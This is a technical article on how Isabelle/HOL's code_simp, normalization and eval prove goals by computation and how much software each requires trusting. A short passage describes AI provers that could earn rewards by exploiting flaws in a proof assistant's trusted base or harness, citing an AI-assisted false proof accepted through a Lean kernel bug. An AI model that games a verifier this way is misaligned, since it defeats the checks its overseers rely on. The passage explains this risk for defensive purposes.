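# Proof by evaluation in Isabelle: how far eval, normalization and code_simp can be trusted

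## What does it mean for Isabelle to check a proof, and what is an oracle?

Isabelle is a proof assistant. People write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks that each proof follows the rules of a logic. It supports several logics, of which higher-order logic is by far the most important. This is a typed logic for reasoning about functions and sets as well as individual objects, and Isabelle with it loaded is called Isabelle/HOL. The seL4 project used Isabelle/HOL to prove the core of an operating system correct, and it played a large part in Flyspeck, the project that verified Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, as Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel recount in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019).

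Most Isabelle proofs use induction, case analysis, or rewriting one side of an equation into the other. Some goals need only a calculation, such as showing that reversing the list [True, False] gives [False, True], or that some forty-digit number is prime. Three Isabelle/HOL commands, code_simp, normalization and eval, prove such goals by computation. Each, if it succeeds, produces a theorem that later proofs can cite like any other. But the three theorems depend on different software, and to see why, one has to know how Isabelle ordinarily makes a theorem.

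### Theorems as values of an abstract type

The design began as a way to save memory. In 1972 Robin Milner was working at Stanford on a proof assistant called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions). Dozens of researchers shared the machine, which could address little more than one megabyte, and complete proofs filled its memory, as Paulson explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022). For the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs.

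Once the proof is gone, something else must stop a program from labelling a falsehood a theorem. Milner's solution was ML, a programming language whose type system supports abstract types. An abstract type hides how its values are represented and lets other code reach them only through a fixed set of functions. Milner made theorems an abstract type, thm, and the functions that produce values of that type were the inference rules of the logic. ML's type checker rejects any program that tries to build a thm in another way. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012) quotes the preface to the 1979 Edinburgh LCF book on this point: "only inferences can compute such values".

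Isabelle works the same way today. The functions that build theorems are in an ML module named Thm, the central module of the kernel, which is the small part of Isabelle that alone may build theorems by the rules of the logic. *The Isabelle/Isar Implementation* (Wenzel, 2025) lists the few primitive rules: use an axiom, assume a proposition, introduce or eliminate an implication, introduce or eliminate a universal quantifier, plus some rules for equality and for substituting terms. For example, the function Thm.implies_elim takes two theorems, Γ₁ ⊢ A ⟹ B and Γ₂ ⊢ A, where Γ₁ and Γ₂ are the hypotheses on which each depends, and returns Γ₁ ∪ Γ₂ ⊢ B. If the conclusion of the second theorem is not the premise A of the first, the function raises an exception instead of returning a theorem.

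These rules belong to a minimal logic called Pure. Higher-order logic is built on Pure and consists of a small number of axioms and a very large library of definitions and proved theorems.

### Theory files, proof methods and ML

Nobody writes proofs by calling Thm.implies_elim by hand. A user writes a theory file, a text that names the theories it builds on and then gives definitions, statements and proofs in order. Isabelle's *Theory ToyList*, a file from the official tutorial, defines lists from scratch, then a function that appends one list to another, then a function that reverses a list. In the notation of the standard library, where # puts an element in front of a list and @ appends two lists, the definition of reversal comes to two equations:

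```
rev []       = []
rev (x # xs) = rev xs @ [x]
```

The tutorial's main theorem is that reversing a list twice gives back the original, rev (rev xs) = xs. The proof text calls two proof methods, which are named procedures that solve a goal or transform it into other goals. The first sets up an induction on xs, and the second, auto, tries to simplify whatever remains. On the first attempt, auto proves the empty-list case but stops partway through the other case, so no theorem results. The tutorial then proves three lemmas about appending and reversing, after which the same two method calls succeed.

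The thousands of lines of search heuristics that make up auto do not have to be trusted, because they are not part of the kernel. To finish a goal, auto has to turn what it has found into calls to kernel functions. In the original LCF arrangement, as Paulson and colleagues describe it, a proof procedure (LCF's word was "tactic") takes a goal and returns subgoals that are supposed to suffice for it, together with a function that is supposed to build the final theorem from theorems for the subgoals. This function is not guaranteed to succeed. If a bug made auto treat a false subgoal as solved, the function would at some point call a kernel function with the wrong arguments, and the result would be an exception or a theorem that does not match the goal. So a faulty proof method can fail or run forever, but it cannot produce a theorem that the kernel's rules do not justify. This is the appeal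 of the LCF design, and it is why Isabelle's developers have been able to add automation for decades without asking anyone to trust it.

Proof methods and the kernel are written in Isabelle/ML, which is Standard ML with Isabelle's own libraries and conventions. Users can also write Isabelle/ML inside a theory file to install new proof methods. Poly/ML, an independent implementation of Standard ML, compiles all this code. Its type checker protects the type thm, so this protection depends on Poly/ML working correctly.

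### The trusted base

The trusted base of a theorem is all the software and declarations that must be correct for an accepted theorem to be a real one. For an ordinary Isabelle proof, it excludes simp, auto and every other proof method, but includes more than the kernel. In January 2012, Schmalz asked on the isabelle-users mailing list how sound Isabelle/HOL is, and named most of the other components: the axioms, the ML compiler and libraries, the operating system, and the hardware. The parser and printer must also be trusted, because a user could configure the parser to read "False" as "True" and then appear to have proved "False".

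A declaration can introduce a contradiction even if Isabelle has no bugs. If a user could postulate a function with f(n) = f(n) + 1, subtracting f(n) from both sides would give 0 = 1. Isabelle/HOL therefore steers users away from raw axioms and toward commands such as primrec, which was used to define rev and accepts only recursions that are certain to terminate. A definition can pass that test and still be wrong, in which case a correct proof about rev would be about a different function from the one the user intended.

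Mark Adams replied to Schmalz with a list of weaknesses in proof assistants, which he had in mind when he wrote his own, HOL Zero. Most LCF-style kernels have a few thousand lines of ML (HOL Light, a smaller relative of Isabelle/HOL, has about 500), and Adams thought that most or perhaps all of the HOL systems had at some point implemented a delicate operation such as substitution incorrectly. He also said he could prove False in HOL Light, without leaving a trace, in about five lines of ML. Makarius Wenzel, Isabelle's chief system developer, answered that Isabelle connects ML to the prover differently, and that its design would make such holes easy to close if they ever mattered in practice. Paulson replied that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug in a theorem prover, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models or wrong axioms.

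That is probably still right about honest users, but Adams replied that once proofs become a commercial product, some contractors will be tempted to exploit whatever holes exist. Ten years later Paulson considered the case of a contractor who hides a gap in a verification, and wrote that designing a proof assistant against such threats "smacks of paranoia". That judgment is harder to defend now. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, which the proof assistant Lean accepted because of a kernel bug that an ordinary user might never have run into. Lean's developers say they pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report, in an account excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

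AI provers constantly put this kind of pressure on a proof assistant. They do so through the harness, the program that sends a model's proof to Isabelle and turns the result into a reward or a score. A model rewarded for accepted proofs gets the same reward for exploiting a flaw in the trusted base as for a real argument, which is why the LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* insists that the harness's designer must be an expert.

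### Oracles

The LCF design has one deliberate exception. An oracle is a registered ML function whose output Isabelle accepts as a theorem without deriving it.

To register an oracle, a programmer passes the kernel function Thm.add_oracle an ML function that returns a cterm, and gets back a function that returns a thm. A cterm is a term that Isabelle has checked only for being well formed and well typed, so even "0 = 1" qualifies. A thm is a theorem, which normally has to be derived using the inference rules, but an oracle produces one without that derivation. An ML function that ignores its input and always returns the proposition False would be a legal oracle, and every other statement follows from False. Wenzel classes oracles logically under the axiom rule, as functions that produce axioms on the fly.

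So only the kernel can make a value of type thm, but it can make one for a statement that nobody has proved.

Isabelle allows oracles because other programs are sometimes much better at finding an answer than at justifying it in small logical steps. Isabelle's reference manual mentions model checkers, computer algebra systems and decision procedures for arithmetic, and leaves it to the user to make sure that the external program is trustworthy enough for the purpose. It adds that errors can come not only from the program itself but also from the translation between Isabelle's logic and the program's.

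Haftmann's manual *Code generation from Isabelle/HOL theories* (2025) gives a small example that decides whether one integer divides another, such as whether 7 divides 62,437,867,527,846,782. Compiled ML code does the arithmetic and returns a truth value, in this case false. The oracle receives that truth value and the original statement, and asserts that the statement equals False. It doesn't check the arithmetic, so if it were given the value true, it would assert that the same statement equals True. Haftmann therefore tells programmers to keep such an oracle inside a local block of ML, where only the code that did the arithmetic can call it.

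Isabelle's kernel tags every theorem that an oracle asserts. All theorems that depend on it inherit the tag, and the command thm_oracles lists the tags. The most familiar oracle is the one behind sorry, the command that lets a user skip a proof for the time being. Logically, a theorem that rests on sorry has the same status as one that rests on a carefully written decision procedure used as an oracle, because both depend on an assertion from outside the kernel. The second theorem is much more likely to be true, but the kernel cannot detect that difference.

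### Code equations

Computing a goal requires a program, which Isabelle/HOL gets from theorems. A code equation is a proved equation that the code generator treats as a line of a program and translates into source text in SML (Standard ML), OCaml, Haskell or Scala. Its general form is f t₁ … tₙ ≡ t, where the left side applies a constant f to arguments and the right side gives the result. The two equations for rev have this form. They define reversal logically and also serve as a program when read from left to right, with x # xs reversed by reversing xs and appending x at the end.

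By default the code generator takes the equations from the definition, but a user may prove others and put them in their place. Reversal is a case where this pays. The program in the definition walks to the end of a growing list at every step, so its running time grows with the square of the length. The SML text that Haftmann prints for rev follows another equation,

```
rev xs = fold (#) xs []
```

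which moves the elements one at a time onto the front of a new list and needs only a single pass. The replacement is safe as far as the logic is concerned, because the new equation has to be a theorem before it can become a code equation. The next step has no such backing. When the code generator translates the equations into SML, it leaves the logic, and no theorem guarantees that the SML program computes what the equations say. Paulson and colleagues called the translation unverified in 2019, though they expected that to change.

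Isabelle can use the same code equations to prove a goal in two ways. It can apply them as rewrite rules inside the logic, replacing left-hand sides with right-hand sides, so that each replacement is a kernel inference. Or it can compile them, run the result, and have an oracle assert the answer. The method code_simp works the first way. It runs no generated program and does not bypass the kernel, and Haftmann rates it highest of the three methods for trust. The other two, normalization and eval, run compiled ML and rely on oracles, so a mistake in the translation can let them prove a false statement, which cannot happen with code_simp.

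## What do code_simp, normalization and eval each do with a goal?

All three methods start from the same code equations, and when they succeed, they turn the goal into True and Isabelle closes it. They differ in how they get a theorem that the goal equals True.

In the Isabelle source, code_simp, normalization and eval all call the same function of the code generator, Code_Thingol.dynamic_conv. It collects the code equations for every function in the goal, then for every function in those equations, and so on. Aehlig, Haftmann and Nipkow's *A compiled implementation of normalisation by evaluation* (2012) describes the rest as a chain of three equations, t₁ = t₂ = t₃ = t₄, where t₁ is the goal. Isabelle first rewrites t₁ into a form t₂ that is better suited to running. For example, Haftmann's manual shows Isabelle replacing x ∈ set xs, which turns a list into a set and tests whether x is in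 it, with member xs x, which searches the list directly. Then an evaluator computes t₃ from t₂, and Isabelle rewrites t₃ back into ordinary notation, t₄. For all three methods, the kernel derives the first and last equations by rewriting. Only the middle equation, t₂ = t₃, depends on the method, since code_simp derives it while eval and normalization have an oracle assert it.

This section uses two goals as examples. The first is 42/12 = 7/2 over the rational numbers. It is ground, meaning it has no free variables, so it can run as a program. The second is rev [a, b, c] = [c, b, a], where a, b and c are variables for unknown elements.

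### code_simp: rewriting inside the logic

The everyday proof method simp runs Isabelle's simplifier, which uses kernel inferences to rewrite a goal with a set of equations until none of them matches. The method code_simp runs the same simplifier with a different set of equations.

The code_simp method, defined in Haftmann's *src/Tools/Code/code_simp.ML* (2021), starts from a small basic set of simplification rules, adds the code equations collected for the goal, and passes the goal to Simplifier.full_rewrite, an ordinary function of the simplifier. It then simplifies the result again using only the basic rules. The file never calls Thm.add_oracle and never generates or compiles ML; the "code" in the method's name refers only to where the equations come from. A theorem proved with code_simp therefore carries an oracle tag only if one of the theorems it used already carried one.

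To compute with rational numbers, Isabelle's library represents each as a pair of integers that have no common factor, with a positive second number. A function called quotient_of returns this pair. On the first example, code_simp goes roughly through these stages:

```
42 / 12 = 7 / 2
quotient_of (42 / 12) = quotient_of (7 / 2)
(7, 2) = (7, 2)
True
```

The code equation for division multiplies out to the pair (42, 12), and cancelling the common factor 6 leaves (7, 2). The display omits most of the steps. Integer multiplication, the greatest common divisor and the comparison of numerals are also programs made of code equations, and code_simp is slow because it carries out every step of them as a kernel inference.

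The compiled methods give slightly different treatment to types like this one, whose representation must satisfy a condition (here, no common factor). The code generator transforms the user's equations before translating them, whereas the simplifier, as Haftmann notes, works with the original theorems.

For the second example, code_simp can use the equation for rev from the previous section, rev xs = fold (#) xs [], and two equations for fold: fold f (x # xs) s = fold f xs (f x s), and fold f [] s = s. The reversal then takes five steps.

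```
rev [a, b, c] = fold (#) [a, b, c] []
              = fold (#) [b, c] [a]
              = fold (#) [c] [b, a]
              = fold (#) [] [c, b, a]
              = [c, b, a]
```

No step depends on what a, b and c are, so they can be variables, and Haftmann therefore calls this technique fully symbolic. code_simp must then compare [c, b, a] with itself. If the equations loaded for the element type cannot prove c = c for a variable c, code_simp leaves that part as a goal, which an ordinary call to simp proves.

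Whether evaluation terminates can depend on the order of rewriting. Given the Fibonacci equation fib n = (if n ≤ 2 then 1 else fib (n − 1) + fib (n − 2)), an engine that rewrote the else branch before settling the test would unfold fib forever. SML avoids this by running only the branch that the test selects. The simplifier gets the same effect from congruence rules, which restrict the parts of a term that it may rewrite. code_simp adds the congruence rules that come with the collected program. Isabelle's *Theory HOL*, which sets up higher-order logic, supplies two more, for "and" and "or". With these, the simplifier rewrites only the left operand until it is True or False.

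If the goal does not reduce to True, code_simp leaves the result as the new goal. It fails only if it has changed nothing. For example, it turns the false goal 42/12 = 3 into False, so the user can at least see that the goal is false.

### eval: compiling a yes-or-no question

Isabelle's *Theory HOL* defines the method eval in two steps. Eval first computes an equation between the goal's conclusion and another proposition, and uses it to replace the conclusion with that proposition. It then tries to close the goal with the theorem True. The code that computes the equation is in a second file, *File ‹Code/code_runtime.ML›*, by Haftmann.

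The code in that file first checks the goal for variables and raises an error if it finds any, so eval stops on rev [a, b, c] = [c, b, a] before generating any code. It can't accept variables because the generated SML represents each Isabelle type by a separate SML type with the same constructors. A list of Booleans, for example, becomes an SML list of SML Booleans, and an SML Boolean must be true or false, so it can't stand for an unknown Boolean. If the user replaces the variables with particular elements, as in rev [1, 2, 3] = [3, 2, 1], eval can run the goal.

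For a ground goal, the code generator writes SML text in a slightly extended form that Haftmann calls the target Eval. The extension concerns propositions. In Isabelle/HOL a truth value, such as the result of comparing two numbers, has the type bool. What one proves has the type prop, which belongs to the underlying logic Pure. A function called Trueprop, which Isabelle normally hides when it prints a goal, turns a bool into a prop. So the first example is really Trueprop (42/12 = 7/2), and a program that runs the goal has to run Trueprop as well. Its code equation is

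```
Trueprop True ≡ holds
```

The proposition `holds` was chosen because it is trivially true. Haftmann's *Theory Tools.Code_Generator* defines it as the statement that the identity function equals itself and proves it by reflexivity. In the generated SML, the type `prop` becomes a type with a single value, `Holds`.

There is no code equation for Trueprop False, so the generated function has only one clause, which maps true to Holds. If the comparison of 42/12 with 7/2 gave false, no clause would match, and SML would raise an exception. A program generated for eval can therefore only return Holds, abort or run forever.

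The rest takes place inside an oracle named holds_by_evaluation. Its ML function has Poly/ML compile the text into the Isabelle process that is already running, and then runs the resulting function. If the outcome is Holds, the oracle asserts

```
(42 / 12 = 7 / 2) ≡ holds
```

Isabelle then rewrites `holds` back into `True`, and the method closes the goal. For any other outcome that the code recognises, the oracle returns the trivial equation `goal ≡ goal`, which leaves the goal unchanged. The theorem `True` does not match that goal, so `eval` fails. Users can read the program that Isabelle compiled by switching on the option `code_runtime_trace`.

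#### Exceptions and partial functions

An example in Haftmann's manual shows why an exception should not count as "false". A queue consists of two lists, one for arriving elements and one for departing elements. The function strict_dequeue returns the next element and the remaining queue, but its code equations do not cover the empty queue. In higher-order logic every function is total, so strict_dequeue has some value on the empty queue, but no theorem determines which. The SML version can only raise an exception on the empty queue.

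The goal strict_dequeue q = strict_dequeue q, where q is the empty queue of integers, is true because it is an instance of x = x. But the program stops before comparing the two sides, and a method that treated this as "false" would be wrong. Eval follows a rule that Haftmann calls the partiality principle. When a pattern is missing or a function has no implementation, the program has produced no result, and one may conclude nothing from that.

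In the source, three SML exceptions count as "no result". SML raises Match when no clause of a function or case expression fits, and Bind when the value in a declaration does not match its pattern. The generated code raises Fail for the constant undefined. Any other exception, such as an arithmetic overflow, also produces no theorem, but Haftmann's code does not catch it, so it would reach the user as an error message.

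Eval can therefore prove a statement but cannot refute one. To prove that 42/12 is not 3, one states 42/12 ≠ 3 as the goal, and the program for that goal returns Holds. This arrangement protects users from a generated program that crashes, but not from one that wrongly returns Holds, in which case Isabelle accepts a false theorem.

#### Why eval does not read a result back

Isabelle also has a command, value, that evaluates an expression and displays the resulting term without producing a theorem. For 42/12, it displays 7/2. To do so, Isabelle has to translate an SML value back into an Isabelle term, and users can reconfigure this translation for their own types. Haftmann writes that Isabelle therefore never treats the translation as trustworthy.

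A proposition needs no such translation, since its evaluation can only return Holds. Haftmann's manual calls this restricted form of evaluation "property conversion". The ML functions also differ in type, with the one behind value handling raw terms and the one behind eval handling checked terms (cterms). If value prints 7/2 for 42/12, a user who wants a theorem can state 42/12 = 7/2 as a goal and call eval. The proof still depends on the translation from logic to SML, but not on the translation back.

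The value command apparently no longer falls back to normalization when evaluation in ML fails, although the manual says it does. A change note in Aehlig and Nipkow's *Testing implementation of normalization by evaluation* (2024), a file of examples that comes with Isabelle, records the removal of that fallback, and the file requests normalization explicitly with value [nbe].

### normalization: running a program on unknowns

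Normalization by evaluation simplifies a term, which may contain variables, by compiling it, running it and reading the result back as a term. Isabelle has offered it since 2007. The design comes from a 2008 conference paper by Klaus Aehlig, Florian Haftmann and Tobias Nipkow, which they revised and extended in 2012.

#### One ML type for every term

The obstacle for eval was that native SML types have no room for an unknown. Normalization gets around this with a single ML datatype, Univ, that holds values of all Isabelle types. In the version that Aehlig and colleagues presented in 2012, a value has one of three forms:

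```
Const (name, args)   a constant applied to some arguments
Var (name, args)     a variable applied to some arguments
Clo (f, args, n)     an ML function f that still needs n arguments
```

The list [a] is then the constant # (the list constructor, named Cons in the ML code) applied to the variable a and the constant for the empty list. Clo, short for "closure", represents functions such as λx. −x and named functions that have so far received too few arguments.

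The ML function apply applies one value to another immediately, and there is no form for an application that has not yet been computed. If the first value is a Const or a Var, apply adds the new argument to its list. If it is a closure that needs more than one further argument, apply stores the new one and lowers the count of arguments still needed. If the closure needs exactly one, apply runs the function, and this is where the real computation happens.

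Each function of the theory becomes an ML function on Univ, with one clause per code equation and one extra. For fold the clauses come to this, in simplified notation (the real code passes the arguments as a single list, last argument first):

```
fold f (Const "Cons" [x, xs]) s = fold f xs (apply (apply f x) s)
fold f (Const "Nil" [])       s = s
fold f ys                     s = Const "fold" [f, ys, s]
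```

The first two clauses are the code equations. The third is a default for arguments that no equation covers. If ys is a variable, neither equation applies, so the function returns the term "fold applied to f, ys and s" as a finished value. This default lets the program run on unknowns. Normalization leaves part of the term uncomputed and continues with the rest, whereas eval would have to raise an exception.

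The default also lets a user add equations that SML patterns cannot express. Suppose a user declares the proved equation (xs @ ys) @ zs = xs @ (ys @ zs) for normalization. Its left-hand side has the function @ in an argument position, where an SML pattern allows only constructors. In Univ an uncomputed @ is another constant with arguments, so a pattern can match it. With this equation, (xs @ [a, b]) @ [c, d] normalizes to xs @ [a, b, c, d].

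#### Reading the result back

When the program has finished, Isabelle turns the Univ value back into a term. A constant or variable with its arguments translates directly. A closure is a compiled ML function, so Isabelle can't inspect its definition. Instead, it applies the closure to a fresh variable u, translates the result back into a term, and puts "λu." in front. For example, the function that prepends the empty list to another list is a closure that takes one more argument. Applied to u, it returns u, so its normal form is λu. u.

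In the 2012 design, the program ran without types. Isabelle recorded the types of the free variables and of the whole term before the run, then reconstructed the rest by type inference afterwards. This can give a result that is too general. In Aehlig and colleagues' example, a constant f accepts a function from any type to itself. The term f (λu. u), with u a Boolean, comes back with u of arbitrary type, which is a different and stronger statement. Normalization therefore accepts a result only if type inference has introduced no new type variables. A result of True is always safe in this respect, because True contains nothing whose type could be made more general.

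In the current code, *src/Tools/nbe.ML* (Aehlig, Nipkow and Haftmann, 2025), every constant now carries the types at which the program used it during the run. Isabelle uses these types to rebuild the term before it runs type inference. The result must still have the same type as the original term, and Isabelle still rejects new type variables with an error.

An oracle named normalization_by_evaluation runs the term t, reads the result back as its normal form t′, and asserts the equation t = t′. This oracle can equate a term with any other term of the same type, whereas eval's oracle can only equate a goal with one fixed, trivially true proposition. The correctness of a theorem from normalization therefore also depends on the steps that read the result back and restore its types.

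#### The two examples

For 42/12 = 7/2, normalization runs the same equations as code_simp, but as compiled functions on Univ. It computes (7, 2) for both sides, compares them and gets True. Aehlig and Nipkow's example file contains a similar goal over the rationals, 42/1704 = 1/284 + 3/142, which normalization proves in one call.

The same file proves rev [a, b, c] = [c, b, a]. The compiled fold moves a, b and c onto a new list without examining them, so two identical lists of unknowns remain to be compared. *Theory HOL* supplies the equation x = x ≡ True for this purpose and marks it to be left out of generated SML, where a pattern may not contain the same variable twice. Normalization compiles the equation to a pattern with two different variables and a test, called same, that checks whether their values agree. The test compares constants and variables with their arguments, but it always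 returns false for two closures because it cannot determine whether two compiled functions are equal. A false result means only that the equation does not apply, and the program then tries the next one.

A further difficulty arises if a, b and c have an arbitrary type 'a. Executable equality in Isabelle/HOL is an operation named equal, which belongs to a type class of the same name. A type class is a collection of types that all provide some operation with stated properties, and here the property is that equal x y holds exactly when x = y. The integers are in the class because someone declared them an instance and proved the property, but an arbitrary 'a is not in it.

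Normalization deals with this by assuming that 'a belongs to the class, computing, and then removing the assumption with a theorem from a second oracle, triv_of_class. This oracle's ML function takes any type and class and returns a theorem that the type belongs to the class, without checking anything. The safeguard is that the surrounding code calls it only for classes that someone has registered as trivial. Registering a class requires a theorem that membership amounts only to an equation between two constants. Isabelle does this in *Theory HOL* for the class equal, where the equation is that = and equal are the same function.

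In practice, triv_of_class therefore asserts that equal also means = on the type 'a. This does not follow from the kernel's rules, because nothing determines what equal means on a type with no declared instance. The assertion would be false for a type on which someone had given equal another meaning. The proof of rev [a, b, c] = [c, b, a] for elements of arbitrary type depends on both triv_of_class and normalization_by_evaluation. The equation 42/12 = 7/2 contains no type variable, so its proof needs only normalization_by_evaluation.

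#### Where normalization gets stuck

Like code_simp, normalization can leave a simplified goal for other methods. In one of Aehlig and Nipkow's examples, normalization computes the first three elements of a list whose tail is unknown, and a plain call to the rule method then finishes the proof.

Two terms can also be equal without having the same normal form. The example file has Isabelle display the normal form of the equation rev (a # b # cs) = rev cs @ [b, a], where cs is an unknown list, but not prove it. With the equations for rev and fold given above, the left side stops at fold (#) cs [b, a], when fold reaches the variable cs. The right side stops at fold (#) cs [] @ [b, a]. These are equal for every cs, but proving it takes an induction, which computation cannot supply. With the original definition of rev as the program, the left side would have become (rev cs @ [b]) @ [a], which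 at least resembles the right side of the equation. The choice of code equations, which makes no difference to the logic, can therefore decide whether normalization succeeds.

### Speed and the choice between the methods

Aehlig and colleagues timed the three techniques on Isabelle 2011, using a laptop with a 2.66 GHz processor. Each technique used the same equations and rewriting order. The first program computed the Ackermann function, a standard stress test for recursion, at 3 and 12. The second rotated a list of ten integers 50 million times. The third used insertion sort to put the integers from 10,000 down to 0 into ascending order. All three goals were ground, as eval requires. The column for rewriting gives times for the simplifier working as it does in code_simp.

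| Program | eval | normalization | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann function | 5 s | 70 s | 3,163 s |
| List rotation | 17 s | 250 s | 128 times normalization (estimate) |
| Insertion sort | 5 s | 110 s | 1,287 times normalization (estimate) |

In these runs, eval was 14 to 22 times as fast as normalization. The simplifier could not handle the larger inputs and ran out of memory on the sorting task, so its figures for rotation and sorting are extrapolated from smaller inputs. These figures are also inconsistent, because the paper's ratios, shown here, imply about nine hours for rotation and 39 hours for sorting, but the times in seconds printed next to them are a hundred times larger. On the Ackermann task, the simplifier took 45 times as long as normalization and more than 600 times as long as eval. The Ackermann figures were measured and agree with each other.

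Compiling also takes time. For the three test programs it took about a tenth of a second or less. For an unusually large program from the Flyspeck project, which came to 1,200 lines of ML, eval needed about one second to generate and compile the code, and normalization needed about 40. Poly/ML spent most of those 40 seconds on a single function whose patterns had become very complicated. So normalization can be slower than code_simp on a small computation that involves many definitions, because rewriting needs no compilation.

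The absolute times are out of date, but the ratios have probably changed less because they follow from the designs. eval works on native SML data, normalization wraps every value in Univ, and code_simp constructs a theorem at each step. Aehlig and colleagues cite later work by Boespflug, who found that normalization by evaluation runs considerably faster if it uses native ML constructors instead of a single form for all constants.

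Haftmann compares how expressive, fast and trustworthy the techniques are. The table also shows any oracles they use and what happens to a goal that does not evaluate to True.

| | code_simp | normalization | eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the manual | simp | nbe | code |
| Expressiveness | Fully symbolic | Partially symbolic; handles functions and uninterpreted symbols | Ground results only |
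| Speed | That of the simplifier | Comparably fast | Considerably faster |
| Trustability | Highest | Considerable stack of code to trust | Layered stack of code to trust, including the user's own code generator setup |
| Oracles | None | normalization_by_evaluation; also triv_of_class for some goals with type variables | holds_by_evaluation |
| Goal that does not become True | Stays in simplified form | Stays in simplified form | Method fails |

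Haftmann does not rank normalization and eval against each other for trust. Only eval is exposed to adaptations, which are declarations that print a logical constant or type as target-language text chosen by the user, with no proof that the two agree. Normalization writes its own ML text and never uses those printing rules, but it has to read a whole term back and restore its types, which eval avoids. An author who worries mainly about somebody else's code generator setup has a reason to prefer normalization, even though it takes 14 times as long to run.

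code_simp can prove a goal as small as 42/12 = 7/2 without an oracle, so there is little reason to use normalization or eval for it. These compiled methods require more trust, so they are worth using only when rewriting would take too long.

### Fixing the program in advance

All three methods use the code equations in force at the point where the proof calls them, which Haftmann calls dynamic evaluation. The same proof text can therefore run different programs in different places. For example, eval may reverse a list using the slow equations of the definition in one theory, and using fold in a later theory, after somebody has proved and declared a better equation.

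This is inconvenient for anyone who writes a proof method in ML that uses evaluation. They test the method with the code equations they know, and a user who later changes those equations could slow it down or break it. Static evaluation, which exists for all three techniques, fixes the equations when the author writes the method. For the simplifier this requires little more than storing the rules, but for normalization every call still invokes the ML compiler.

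For evaluation in ML, Haftmann provides a faster form called a computation. The author lists in advance the constants that may occur in an input, such as addition, multiplication and sum_list on the natural numbers, along with 0 and the successor function Suc. While compiling the author's ML code, Isabelle generates an ML function f_C for each listed constant C, and also a translator φ, which takes an Isabelle term to its ML value. The translator obeys one rule:

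```
φ (C t₁ … tₙ) = f_C (φ t₁) … (φ tₙ)
```

When φ later receives the term sum_list [Suc 0, Suc (Suc 0)] * Suc (Suc 0), it works from the outside in. It finds multiplication, translates the two factors to 3 and 2, and calls the compiled multiplication, which returns 6. Neither the code generator nor the compiler has to run again, which saves time in a proof method that evaluates thousands of small terms. But φ accepts only the listed constants, each at one fixed type, and no λ-abstractions. Haftmann writes that supporting abstractions is possible in theory but would add to the code one has to trust.

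A computation returns an ML value, and the author decides how to get a theorem from it. The quick way is to use an oracle, as in the divisibility example of the previous section, but the value can also serve as a hint for a proof that the kernel checks. For authors who only want to confirm propositions, the variant computation_check comes with its own oracle, holds. The oracle's ML function takes any proposition and asserts that it is equivalent to the trivially true one, without running anything. Haftmann therefore keeps it in a local block of ML, like the divisibility oracle. Theorems proved this way carry the tag holds, while those proved by eval carry holds_by_evaluation, so anyone searching a development for compiled evaluation has to look for both.

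## How much more software must be trusted?

The kernel derives every step of a code_simp proof, but eval and normalization also require trust in everything that could make the generated program give a wrong answer. How much more must be trusted depends on how Isabelle turns proved equations into a program and on which declarations about the target language the imported theories contain.

### From theorems to SML text

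Haftmann divides the code generator's work into four stages. The goal 3 ∈ set [1, 2, 3], over the integers, is a convenient example because every stage visibly affects it.

The first stage collects the code equations, all of which are theorems.

The second stage, preprocessing, transforms these theorems into others that suit a program better. Isabelle uses the simplifier for this, with a special set of rules, and also function transformers, which are ML functions that take the list of equations for a constant and return a new list. One of them removes pattern matching on 0 and Suc from functions on natural numbers. A function transformer may contain any ML code its author likes, but the equations it returns have the type thm, so nobody has to trust it. After preprocessing, the goal reads member [1, 2, 3] 3, and the equations for member are

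```
member []       y = False
member (x # xs) y = (x = y ∨ member xs y)
```

In the third stage, Isabelle translates the equations into a program in a small intermediate language, nicknamed Mini-Haskell. Mini-Haskell statements declare datatypes (`data`), functions (`fun`), type classes (`class`) and instances of classes (`inst`). The program is not a theorem, and the kernel does not check that it agrees with the equations.

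The fourth stage, serialisation, prints the program as text in the target language. In SML the two equations come out roughly as

```
member d []        y = false
member d (x :: xs) y = equal d x y orelse member d xs y
```

The extra argument d is a dictionary, a record that holds the equality test for the type of the elements. SML has a built-in equality test, but using it could be unsound. *Code Generation via Higher-Order Rewrite Systems* (Haftmann and Nipkow, 2010) gives the example of a program that stores a queue as two lists, where the pairs ([c, b], [a]) and ([c], [a, b]) represent the same queue. SML's test would return false for these two pairs, so eval could prove that a queue is not equal to itself. Isabelle's equality test is therefore a function with code equations, which a person or an automatic procedure has to prove for each type.

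Only the last two stages happen outside the logic. Haftmann writes that keeping this layer as thin as possible minimizes the amount of code that must be trusted. code_simp also goes through the third stage, since it shares the function that collects the equations, but it uses the result only to choose theorems and rewriting rules for the simplifier. A mistake there could make code_simp fail, but could not make it prove a false statement.

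### Running a program as rewriting

Suppose that the two unchecked stages work as intended. Then a run of the program on the example amounts to this:

```
member [1, 2, 3] 3 = (1 = 3 ∨ member [2, 3] 3)
                   = member [2, 3] 3
                   = (2 = 3 ∨ member [3] 3)
                   = member [3] 3
                   = (3 = 3 ∨ member [] 3)
                   = True
```

Each line follows from the previous one by a code equation, so the kernel could take the same steps, as it does for code_simp. The compiled program takes these steps without recording them. Haftmann calls the principle behind this translation shallow embedding. Constants, types and classes of the logic become functions, types and classes of the program, and the program's meaning is its set of equations. The program implements a higher-order rewrite system, which is a set of rules for replacing terms that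 may contain functions.

The argument gives partial correctness, meaning that if the program is started on a term t and stops with the value v, then t = v follows from the code equations. The program may also never stop. For example, a user could declare f x = f x, which is true for every function f, as the only code equation for f. The program would then run forever, which is inconvenient but proves nothing false.

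The order of evaluation does not matter, because any chain of equations from a goal to True proves the goal. The same reasoning covers SML, which computes a function's arguments before calling it, and Haskell, which computes them only when they are needed. It requires the program to be pure, meaning free of side effects. The generator produces pure programs by default, though Paulson and colleagues describe an extension, Imperative HOL, that translates suitable definitions into imperative code.

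### What the paper proof covers

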